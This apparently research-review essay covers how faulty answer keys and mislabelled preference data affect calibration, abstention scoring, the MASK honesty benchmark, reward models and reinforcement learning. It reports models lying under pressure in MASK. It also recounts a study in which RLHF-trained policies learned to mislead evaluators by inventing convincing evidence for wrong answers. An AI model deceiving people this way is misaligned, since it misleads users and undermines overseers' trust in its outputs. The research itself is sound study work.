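The distortion from wrong answer keys grows with the model's confidence. Real overconfidence often produces the same pattern, so the tester cannot distinguish it from errors in the key using these figures alone. Auditing the confident "mistakes" and comparing the figures before and after would help, particularly since Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was linked to errors in Humanity's Last Exam.

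An answer key with errors can also hide overconfidence. Suppose 10 per cent of the key's answers are wrong, and a model has learned these mistakes, so it matches all of the wrong answers and 94.4 per cent of the correct ones. It scores 95 per cent. If it states 95 per cent confidence in each answer, it seems perfectly calibrated, but only 85 per cent of its answers are true.

If developers use the same key for training, they teach the first model to doubt what it knows. A common method is to penalise the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for an answer marked correct and 0 for one marked incorrect. If the model states confidence *c* on questions where it matches the key 86 per cent of the time, its average penalty is

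0.86(1 − *c*)² + 0.14*c*²

which is smallest when *c* is 0.86. The model therefore learns to say 86 per cent about answers that are right 95 per cent of the time. That is an accurate forecast of its marks, and a simple case of training that rewards a model for predicting the evaluator.

If errors are more common in some subjects than others, the false doubt will be uneven too. In the virology section of MMLU, Gema and colleagues found that the key listed the wrong option for a third of the questions they sampled. A model that was right on 95 per cent of such questions would match the key on about 64 per cent. If the model could recognise the subject, training would teach it to state 64 per cent confidence about viruses and remain confident about everything else.

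Some training methods use a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit and is very large for a confident answer marked wrong. If a model is always right and always 99.9 per cent sure, but 2 per cent of the reference answers are wrong, those wrong reference answers will account for about 99 per cent of its total penalty.

### Abstention

Some tests let a model decline to answer and deduct points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and declining earns nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average by answering. This is positive if *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if its probability of being right is above 75 per cent.

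If some keys are false, the model needs to be surer than that, because it can lose points for a right answer. For yes-or-no questions with random errors, answering pays only if *p* is above

(*k*/(1 + *k*) − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

| Points lost for a wrong answer | All keys correct | 2% of keys false | 10% of keys false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 76% | 81% |
| 9 | 90% | 92% | 100% |
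| 19 | 95% | 97% | never pays |

If a test gives one point for a correct answer, zero for declining and minus nine for a wrong answer, and 10 per cent of the answers in its key are wrong, even a model that is justifiably certain of its answer gains nothing on average by giving it. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time should earn half a point per question, but with the faulty key it loses 0.4 points per question and scores worse than a model that declines every question.

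However much a model knows, it loses points on average by answering if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the share of keys that are false. That limit is 49 points if 2 per cent of the keys are false, but only about two points if a third are, as in the virology questions. A model that could recognise a subject with so many false keys would learn from this reward to decline questions it could answer correctly.

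SimpleQA handles abstention more gently. Its checker grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This simplifies to

2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

On the version by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5 per cent of the questions and got 54.1 per cent of those right. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly all of them and got 55.9 per cent right. Claude's final score was 28.3, about half of Gemini's 55.6, because it left so many questions unanswered.

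Under this formula, answering one more question raises the score if the chance of matching the key is more than half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise its score by answering whenever that chance is above 27.8 per cent, so the score does little to discourage guessing. However, false keys hardly change which questions a model should answer. If they reduce every chance of a match by a tenth, they also reduce the score by a tenth, and the model should attempt the same questions as before. Test designers who want heavier penalties for guessing need a key with fewer errors.

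### Lying

The MASK benchmark by Ren and colleagues is less vulnerable to wrong answer keys because it defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief. It has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each example concerns one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent.

The tester first gives the model a pressure prompt, which describes a realistic situation with a reason to misstate a fact. For example, the model might have to write a press statement for an organisation that the true figure would embarrass. The tester then asks about the same fact three times, neutrally. If the proposition is yes-or-no, the tester also asks two questions about related details. The tester counts the model as having no belief if its neutral answers are inconsistent or it doesn't know the answer.

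A second language model, the judge, reads each response and records what the response implies about the proposition. It treats vague phrases such as "some people say" as no answer. A program then compares the results. The tested model has lied if its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the recorded truth.

If the recorded truths included the false key about blood lactate, a model that believed lactate rises but said under pressure that it falls would still count as lying. If 5 per cent of the recorded truths were wrong, a model's accuracy score could be off by up to 5 points, but its honesty score would stay the same.

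Measuring honesty separately from accuracy matters because the two scores can move in opposite directions. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 per cent. Some newer models still lie often. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports honesty scores of 55 for a Gemma 4 model and 58 for Kimi K2.5 on the public examples. Despite these similar scores, Gemma won 36.5 per cent of the time as the impostor in a game of deception and Kimi won 66.7 per cent, so the honesty score is a poor guide to how well a model deceives.

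Some of the reference answers in MASK may be wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied them, and a person looked up the answer only if the two models disagreed. Kim and colleagues' results on shared errors suggest that two models will sometimes agree on a false answer. The lead researchers reviewed nearly every example by hand, which should have caught some of these cases. Any that remain will raise the accuracy scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and models that make the same mistakes.

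A factual error can still affect the honesty score if the person who wrote the pressure prompt made it. If the writer wrongly believed that lactate falls, the prompt would push the model to say that lactate rises. A model that believes lactate rises can comply without lying, and it then gets credit for honesty on an example that put no pressure on it to lie.

One group of MASK examples has no neutral questions. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) gives the model private facts and a reason to misrepresent them. MASK treats those facts as the model's belief, so it still compares the model's answer with a reference. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), which used the benchmark's own code, describes the honesty score as consistency with the model's belief "or the ground truth". If the reference misstates a fact from the prompt, an honest answer can count as a lie.

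In the other examples, the neutral questions may fail to reveal what the model believes. A model that does not know the answer may contradict itself by chance. If it picked yes or no at random each time, its three direct answers would agree a quarter of the time, and its statement under pressure would differ from them in half of those cases, so the test would record a lie in 12.5 per cent of such examples. The two extra questions would reduce this to about 3 per cent if they worked as independent checks. They would not help if the model had learned from a wrong training key to give a false answer consistently. MASK would record that answer as the model's belief and count repeating it under pressure as honest.

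The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so evasion and missing beliefs also raise it. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1 per cent of the examples and so scores 86.9, compared with 73.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it was explicitly honest in only 13.9 per cent of them, against Claude's 47.6. In the other 73 per cent, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. When Ren and colleagues excluded the examples where a model had no belief, larger models still tended to lie more, though the correlation was weaker.

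The judge is another source of error. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic result for lying agreed with their labels 86.4 per cent of the time. That error rate, roughly one example in seven, is large compared with the gap between, say, GPT-4o (44.5 per cent lies) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (48.4 per cent). Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied. Its replies matched the automatic result in 83.6 per cent of the cases that MASK had classed as clearly honest or clearly a lie.

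The judge also checks only whether a response contradicts the one chosen proposition, so it can miss other kinds of deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compared the MASK labels with those of a model that read the whole conversation, including the system prompt, and found low agreement. That model often found lies in conversations labelled honest in MASK, and the researchers frequently agreed with it when they read examples themselves. They consider this less serious for MASK's original purpose, comparing how often different models lie, than for research that depends on knowing whether a particular response is a lie.

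## How mistaken preference labels change a reward model

Mistaken labels on preference pairs do a reward model much more harm when raters make the same mistake on similar pairs.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The probability that a rater prefers *y* to another response *y*′ then depends only on the gap between the two scores:

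P(*y* preferred to *y*′) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If *y* is ahead by 2.20, it is 90 per cent.

Developers train the model by reducing its average loss over the preference pairs. The loss on one pair is

−log σ(*r*(*x*, chosen response) − *r*(*x*, rejected response))

Each label pushes the gap between the two responses' scores towards the rater's choice, in proportion to the probability that the model currently gives the other response. At a gap of 2.20, the model gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.9, so a label that agrees with the model pushes with a strength of 0.1, and one that disagrees pushes the other way with a strength of 0.9. Nine agreeing labels therefore balance one disagreeing label, and the gap settles at 2.20 when raters choose the higher-scoring response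 nine times in ten. In general, if a share *p* of the labels on some recognisable kind of pair favour one response, the gap settles at log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

### Random flips

Suppose that someone flips each label with probability *f*, whatever the pair contains. A label now favours the better response if the rater chose it and nobody flipped the label, or if the rater rejected it and somebody did. The share of labels favouring the better response becomes

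(1 − *f*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) = (1 − 2*f*)*p* + *f*

With *p* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.2, this is 0.74, and the learned gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The better response still gets the higher score, as it does for any *f* below one half, because the label errors multiply *p* − 1/2 by 1 − 2*f*, which is positive. Random errors in the answer key of a true-or-false benchmark shrink the gap between two models' scores by the same factor.

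| Raters who choose the better response | Learned gap | Share after 20% flips | Learned gap after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

Flipped labels shrink the reward gap most for strong preferences. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, even a unanimous preference gives a gap of only 1.39, so the reward model has trouble distinguishing a terrible response from one that is only slightly worse than the preferred response. Some training methods correct the loss for a known flip rate.

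The calculation assumes plenty of data. If the training set has only five pairs of one kind, the probability that most of their labels favour the better response is 99.1 per cent when *p* is 0.9, but only 88.6 per cent when it is 0.74. The calculation also assumes that the model learns what similar pairs have in common. A large model trained for long enough can instead memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs did not decline with longer training when the data contained no incorrect preferences. When the data did contain them, offsetting the harm took a substantial amount of good data.

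In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters graded each preference on a seven-point scale. They replaced some of the training labels with random points on the scale, trained a reward model on the corrupted data, and tested it on two unaltered benchmarks.

Replacing a preference label with a random point on a seven-point scale reverses the preference three times in seven and turns it into a tie once in seven. Replacing half the labels this way therefore reverses only about 21 per cent of all labels.

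| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed (approximate) | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The reward model kept most of its accuracy with a fifth of the preferences reversed, as expected from the formula. The loss of 8.6 points on RewardBench is probably due to the small dataset, which has fewer than 9,000 training pairs. At 25 per cent corruption, accuracy matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench, though Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance matched the baseline. That drop could be due to chance, since they ran each condition once and scores in their other noise test rose and fell by almost as much.

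Afsharrad and colleagues also ran a test they call "systematic shift noise", in which they moved labels one point up or down the scale at random. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent even when they moved every label. A one-point shift can't reverse a preference, and its direction doesn't depend on the pair, so these errors are not systematic in the sense that matters here. The reward model was also a variant of Bradley-Terry that learns from the strength of each preference. The plain version may tolerate noise less well, but they did not test it with corrupted labels.

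### When raters cannot check the answer

Suppose that every pair contains a correct but hesitant answer and a confident false one. On four pairs in five, the raters can check the facts, and they choose the correct answer 90 per cent of the time. On the rest they can't, and they choose the confident answer 70 per cent of the time. In all, 22 per cent of the labels favour a false answer. Flipping 15 per cent of the labels at random would produce the same total if raters had chosen the correct answer 90 per cent of the time on every pair.

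| | Pairs that raters can check | Pairs that raters cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips: labels favouring the correct answer | 78% | 78% |
| Random flips: learned gap | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Systematic error: labels favouring the correct answer | 90% | 30% |
| Systematic error: learned gap | 2.20 | −0.85 |

A reward model trained on randomly flipped labels still scores the correct answer higher on every question, but systematic errors make it score the false answer higher on every question that raters can't check. More data makes this worse, because the majority of labels on such a question favours the false answer 92 per cent of the time with 11 labels and more than 99.99 per cent with 101.

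The reward model learns the reversal only if it can distinguish these questions from the others. If it can't, it learns a single gap of 1.27 for all of them, which favors the correct answer. But questions that raters can't check often have something in common, such as a specialist subject or a long source document. A better reward model is more likely to detect the common feature and learn the raters' mistake.

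The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common errors in preference data: "confidence bias", where raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, and a bias towards longer answers. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, found examples in HelpSteer2. In one, a student asked for studies of road-reporting systems, and the response listed titles attributed to real organisations. The researchers could not verify any of the titles, but the rater gave the response 4 out of 4 for helpfulness. Another response, to a very similar request, cited equally unverifiable statistics and got 1. The researchers suggest that raters favour fluent, well-formatted inventions.

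The best-known experiment on how such errors affect a policy is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a policy with a reward model of this kind. In the main task, the policy answered a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. The researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two models.

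They also trained a policy to write programs. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their evaluators, who typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

People then judged 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after it, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten for each program. In all three cases, they approved more of the outputs from after the training, although the share of correct outputs barely changed.

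| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rates for wrong outputs come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so an easier or harder mix of questions can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model had become better at defending false answers, inventing more convincing evidence and contradicting itself less. In one case it made up economic statistics to support a wrong answer, and the evaluator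 cited them as the reason for agreeing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the policy became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll showed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training set-up had serious faults. The reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could score only how persuasive an argument sounded. The policy was given the passage, but the code cut it so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. In their rerun of the original set-up, the policy learned to give the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

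Chandna and colleagues then corrected the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer policy model that could read long texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, but had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the policy did little better than guessing.

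One of the original researchers replied that human judges in earlier work had not been given the whole passage either. The critics answered that those judges had other sources of information, and that the 2024 paper never mentions the restriction. The critics did not repeat the human study, the version with the other reward model or the programming experiment, although they found that the code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only that the experiment measures how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

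The rerun fits the example of raters who can't check answers. In both experiments the reward model learned from the same kind of votes, but it favoured correct answers only when it had the passage. The original figures are therefore better evidence about training without access to the facts than about RLHF in general. They also show that hurried raters are unreliable. Even before the training, people approved more than 40 per cent of the wrong answers about passages they had in front of them but didn't have time to read in full.

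### How many labels in HH-RLHF are wrong

HH-RLHF is a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. It has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Estimates of how many of its labels are wrong vary widely.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give one of the highest estimates of the error rate, 38.97 per cent, in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, a program based on confident learning, the algorithm from Northcutt and colleagues' study, and it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. There are exactly twice as many samples as training pairs, so they apparently split each pair and treated the chosen response as a good example and the rejected one as a bad example.

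Splitting preference pairs into single responses labeled good or bad creates errors that were not in the data. Suppose one pair contains responses worth 9 and 8 out of 10, another contains responses worth 3 and 2, and the rater chooses the better response in each. After the split, the response worth 8 is labeled bad and the one worth 3 is labeled good. A program that checks responses one at a time will probably flag both labels as errors, although the rater compared both pairs correctly.

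Pan and colleagues' results on the other datasets support this explanation. The program flagged 48 per cent of the samples in SHP, which also consists of comparisons, but only 1 to 6 per cent in three datasets where they could use ratings of single responses.

A rate of 39 per cent is also hard to reconcile with how well models predict the labels. If 39 per cent of the comparisons were reversed at random, a model that always identified the better response would agree with only 61 per cent of the labels. The models that Song and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF agreed with 68 to 69 per cent of the test labels. If 39 per cent of those labels were wrong, the models could have reached that level only by learning to predict many of the errors.

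Song and colleagues estimated the error rate using another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as arbitrator. It marked 18.4 per cent of randomly chosen test labels and 14.9 per cent of randomly chosen training labels as wrong. The arbitrator compared the two responses in each pair, which avoided the problem of judging each one alone. Its instructions were to mark a label as wrong only if it was "objectively" wrong and to ignore matters of taste, which lowers the estimate. However, it saw each pair next to a similar pair that seemed to contradict it, which may have raised the estimate.

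A third approach counts the labels that conflict with a reward model's scores. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 25 per cent of HH-RLHF labels for which its reward model scored the rejected response higher. A policy trained on the flipped labels improved more than one trained on the originals, and the paper concludes that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. If so, more than half of the flipped labels were originally wrong, which is more than 12.5 per cent of the dataset. But the policy may also have improved because the flipped labels were more consistent with one another.

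In some methods, researchers choose the error rate rather than measure it. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), which compares ways of cleaning preference data, describes one that ranks pairs by the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses and treats a fixed percentage with the lowest gaps as errors. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, for example, the researchers regarded most of the lowest 10 per cent as mislabelled.

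| Source | What the figure counts | Share of HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Single responses whose status as chosen or rejected looks wrong to Cleanlab | 39% |
| Song and colleagues | Test pairs on which one of three models picks the rejected response | 35% to 39% |
| *RLTHF* | Pairs in which a reward model scores the rejected response higher | 25% |
| Song and colleagues | Random test labels that an arbitrator calls clearly wrong | 18.4% |
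| Song and colleagues | Random training labels that an arbitrator calls clearly wrong | 14.9% |
| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* | Pairs with the lowest average reward gap across several models | 10%, set in advance |

The arbitrator's rates are the closest measure of the share of wrong labels, but they depend on which model arbitrates. On one set of suspicious test pairs, Gemini found a clear error in 38.4 per cent, Llama 4 Maverick in 35.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 25.2 per cent. If Claude's rate were lower than Gemini's by the same proportion on random pairs, the rate for the test labels would be about 12 per cent instead of 18.4.

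### Labels that contradict their neighbours

Song and colleagues at Google searched for the wrong labels by checking which ones conflict with the labels on similar pairs, so that an arbitrator would not have to read all 160,800 pairs.

For each pair, the researchers used a program to find the 15 other pairs with the most similar prompts. They gave a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, the conversation with both responses and recorded the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. They repeated this 15 times, each time adding one of the similar pairs, with its label, as an example. They averaged the changes in log-probability from the first run and compared the result with the averages for the similar pairs.

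They flagged pairs at both extremes. At the negative end, the model gave the label a reasonable probability without examples, but a much lower one when shown how raters had labelled similar pairs. At the positive end, the label's initial probability was so low that almost any example raised it. The arbitrator then read each flagged pair beside the neighbour that had lowered the label's probability the most, and decided whether either label was clearly wrong.

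In the test set, they flagged 450 pairs, and the arbitrator confirmed 191 errors among these and their neighbours. In one pair, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is safe to drive. The rater preferred a response that suggested trying to drive as a test over one that advised taking a bus or a taxi. The test set probably contains many more errors, because a rate of 18.4 per cent would mean almost 1,600 wrong labels.

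Song and colleagues then asked three models, one of which they had trained on HH-RLHF, to choose the better response. The models disagreed with the human label on 35 to 39 per cent of all test pairs but on 73 to 83 per cent of the confirmed errors. On the 38 errors that all three arbitrators confirmed, they disagreed 87 to 95 per cent of the time. (Other benchmarks for reward models contain mislabelled pairs too.)

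Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers selected the pairs. Two of the three models belong to the same Qwen family as the model that flagged the labels, so they were likely to disagree with the same labels. The three models also disagreed with 53 to 61 per cent of the flagged labels that the arbitrator had cleared, so the arbitrator's verdict accounts for only about 20 to 30 points of the 35-to-48-point rise.

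The arbitrators are language models, and Song and colleagues collected no new human labels to check them. Any two arbitrators agreed on 60 to 68 per cent of the suspicious test pairs. They would have agreed on 53 to 57 per cent by chance, given how often each found errors. The verdict on any one pair is therefore uncertain, and the 38 unanimous errors are much more secure than the 191. Even unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models share many mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that shared mistakes may partly explain why the models and the arbitrators agree.

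### Training on repaired labels

The same procedure flagged 8,500 training pairs. The arbitrator found errors in 32.4 per cent of them, about twice the rate for random pairs. When the researchers included the neighbours, the arbitrator confirmed 3,873 errors in total.

Song and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to test how these errors affect training. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself, without a separate reward model, and scores a response by how much more likely training has made it. After training on the uncorrected data, the model gave the response labelled as better a higher score in 71 per cent of a sample of ordinary pairs, but in only 41 per cent of the pairs confirmed as mislabelled. Although it had trained on those wrong labels, it still tended to score the other response higher, because the labels on similar pairs outweighed them.

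They then trained the model from scratch on four versions of the data. The first was the original, and for the second they deleted the confirmed errors. For the third, they reversed 2,890 of the wrong labels and deleted 974 pairs in which the arbitrator had found fault with both of the labels being compared. For the fourth, they deleted nearly all the flagged pairs, regardless of the arbitrator's decisions. The table shows the share of test pairs on which each model gave the higher score to the response labelled as better.

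| Test pairs | Original data | Errors deleted | Errors repaired | All flagged pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with the original labels (8,535) | 68.45% | 68.76% | 68.96% | 68.79% |
| All, with errors repaired or removed (8,486) | 69.18% | 69.57% | 69.77% | 69.71% |
| Only pairs with a reversed label (142) | 69.01% | 71.83% | 70.42% | 72.54% |
| Only reversals that at least two arbitrators supported (97) | 76.29% | 75.26% | 77.32% | 79.38% |

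The best version improved accuracy by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points overall and by 3.1 to 3.5 points on the repaired test pairs. The larger gains amount to only five more correct pairs out of 142 and three out of 97, and both come from the version that did not use the arbitrator. The overall gain is also uncertain, because a second run on the repaired data, with an earlier version of the training software, scored 68.55 per cent on the original test labels, only 0.1 points above the model trained on the original data.

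Song and colleagues therefore ran a more careful comparison, in which they took one partly trained model and finished its training five times on the repaired data and five times on the original. Every model finished on the repaired data did better on the 142 reversed pairs than every model finished on the original, by 3.6 points on average. Across the whole repaired test set, the average gain was only 0.15 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The two groups differed only in the last fifth of their training, so the comparison probably understates how much repairing the data can help.

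The gain on the 142 reversed test pairs seems real, but it reflects agreement with Gemini more than accuracy. Gemini's verdicts determined both how the training labels were repaired and which answers counted as correct on those pairs.

The small overall gains are consistent with the flip formula. If 14.9 per cent of the training labels are wrong, that is about 24,000 errors, and the repair dealt with fewer than one in six of them. Lowering a random flip rate from 14.9 to 12.5 per cent would raise a learned gap from 1.27 to 1.39 without changing which response scores higher. In the repeated runs, the average score gap between the two responses grew reliably, but accuracy hardly changed.

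The method is also better at finding errors that other labels would have outweighed anyway, because a label stands out when raters judged similar pairs differently. If raters make the same mistake on all the similar pairs, as they might with confident answers that they can't check, the labels agree and the examples don't reveal the error. The small model may still rate such a label as implausible on its own, but only if its judgement is more accurate than the raters'. The arbitrator still found fault with 11.2 per cent of the training pairs that fitted best with their neighbours.

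## Reinforcement learning against a wrong answer key

A reward model learns one scoring rule from many labels, so scattered mistakes partly cancel before they reach the policy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lacks this step because it scores the policy directly against the answer key. Researchers disagree about how much harm wrong keys do overall. Some report that policies learn almost as well from wrong labels as from right ones, while others report that wrong labels lower accuracy by about ten points.

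### One question with a false key

Most of this research uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which measures each of the policy's responses to a question against the average of the group. If response *i* gets the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less likely, and its size determines how strong the push is.

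Suppose the policy answers a question 16 times. Twelve of the responses are correct, and the other four make the same mistake as the key. The four wrong responses get a reward of one and the twelve correct ones get zero. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, which gives these advantages:

- each wrong response: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- each correct response: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

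The policy answered this question correctly three times in four. With a correct key, each correct response would get an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The false key reverses the signs but leaves the magnitudes unchanged, so training on this question makes the policy answer it correctly less often.

A wrong answer key can reinforce even a mistake the policy rarely makes, because GRPO gives rewarded responses a larger advantage when they are rarer in the group. If a share *q* of the group earns the reward, each rewarded response has an advantage of √((1 − *q*)/*q*), so a single response that matches the wrong key among 16 gets +3.87.

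If no response matches the false key, all 16 rewards are zero, so every response is average and every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing from the question, and some computing time is wasted. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such a key "inactive", and call a false key "active" if the policy can produce its answer. If a policy gives the key's answer 1 per cent of the time, there is an 85 per cent chance that none of its 16 responses will match the key. At 5 per cent, the chance is 44 per cent. A key that is false because software misread a digit will therefore usually do little harm, but one that contains a common misconception will often do harm.

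Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 800 mathematics problems with a share of the keys replaced. The inactive keys were strings the model was unlikely to write, and the active keys were wrong answers it had just written. The table shows the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8 before training.

| Keys replaced | Inactive false keys | Active false keys |
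|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

When 90 per cent of the keys were inactive, only 80 problems had a usable key, but the model still gained 11 points. When 90 per cent were active, it lost 3 points. At shares between 30 and 70 per cent, results for the two kinds differed by less than two points, which could be chance. The gap was clearer on three tests outside the training subject, where scores were 4 to 8 points lower with active keys than with inactive ones at every share up to 70 per cent.

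The active keys in this experiment changed with the policy, so they always matched an answer it was currently giving. In practice, a false key stays fixed, so it could do less harm if the policy stops giving that answer, or more if the policy settles on it.

### Youden's index and the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does when the checker makes mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. On average, *p* changes at the rate

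−η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. *J* is Youden's index, the reward rate for correct responses minus the rate for incorrect ones.

*J* is the only factor in the formula that can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of learning. When *J* is positive, wrong answers become rarer, but more slowly when *J* is lower. When *J* is zero, the formula predicts no change, and when *J* is negative, wrong answers become more common until nearly all answers are wrong. The last factor is largest when *p* is one half, so the policy learns fastest on questions it gets right about half the time. It is zero when *p* is one, so the policy can't learn from a question it never answers correctly.

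Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems. They treated the verdicts of the problems' tests as correct and reversed them at random, at one fixed rate for correct programs and another for incorrect ones. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| *J* | Incorrect programs rewarded | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training | Change (points) |
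|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Learning changed direction at *J* = 0, as the theory predicts. A *J* of only −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. However, Rad and colleagues note that the true *J* may have been even lower, because the training software gave zero reward to responses that exceeded the length limit.

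The two runs with *J* at 0.3 differ because σ differs. When the policy is usually wrong and the checker rejects most programs, the rewards vary little, so σ is small and each rare reward has a large effect. At an accuracy of 12.8 per cent, the formula predicts that the policy will at first learn 2.3 times as fast from a checker that rejects correct programs as from one that accepts incorrect programs. The measured gains were 3.2 and 1.8 points, respectively. The formula is only a rough guide to speed, however, because it predicts the same initial speed for the run with *J* at 0.7 as for the better of these two, but the run with *J* at 0.7 gained nearly twice as much.

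Rad and colleagues conclude that errors with a positive *J* change the rate of learning but not its "fate". Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the runs ended after two passes through the data, when the noisy ones were still behind. Their theory also includes an exception for training with a KL penalty, which is commonly added to pull the policy back towards the original model. The reward and the penalty then balance at an accuracy that depends on *J*, so longer training doesn't close the gap.

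### What an average *J* hides

Random reversals lower *J* by the same amount on every question, whereas a false key lowers it only on the question with that key. If the checker works properly, no correct response to that question earns the reward. *J* is then zero minus the share of incorrect responses that match the key, so it is never positive. In the example with 16 responses, *J* is −1 because all four wrong responses matched. It would be −0.5 if half of them had matched, and zero if none had.

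Averaging *J* over the whole dataset hides this. Suppose 10 per cent of the keys are false, and 60 per cent of the wrong responses to those questions match the key. *J* is 1 on the questions with correct keys and −0.6 on the rest, so the average is 0.84. A checker that reversed 8 per cent of its verdicts at random would also have a *J* of 0.84. The random checker would slow the policy's improvement a little on every question, whereas the false keys would train it towards wrong answers on one question in ten.

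The share of correct rewards can be just as misleading. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which the policy's own most common answer served as the answer key. At the start, only 37 per cent of these keys were correct, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. The policy's wrong answers varied so much that they seldom matched a wrong key, so they usually received no reward, which was correct.

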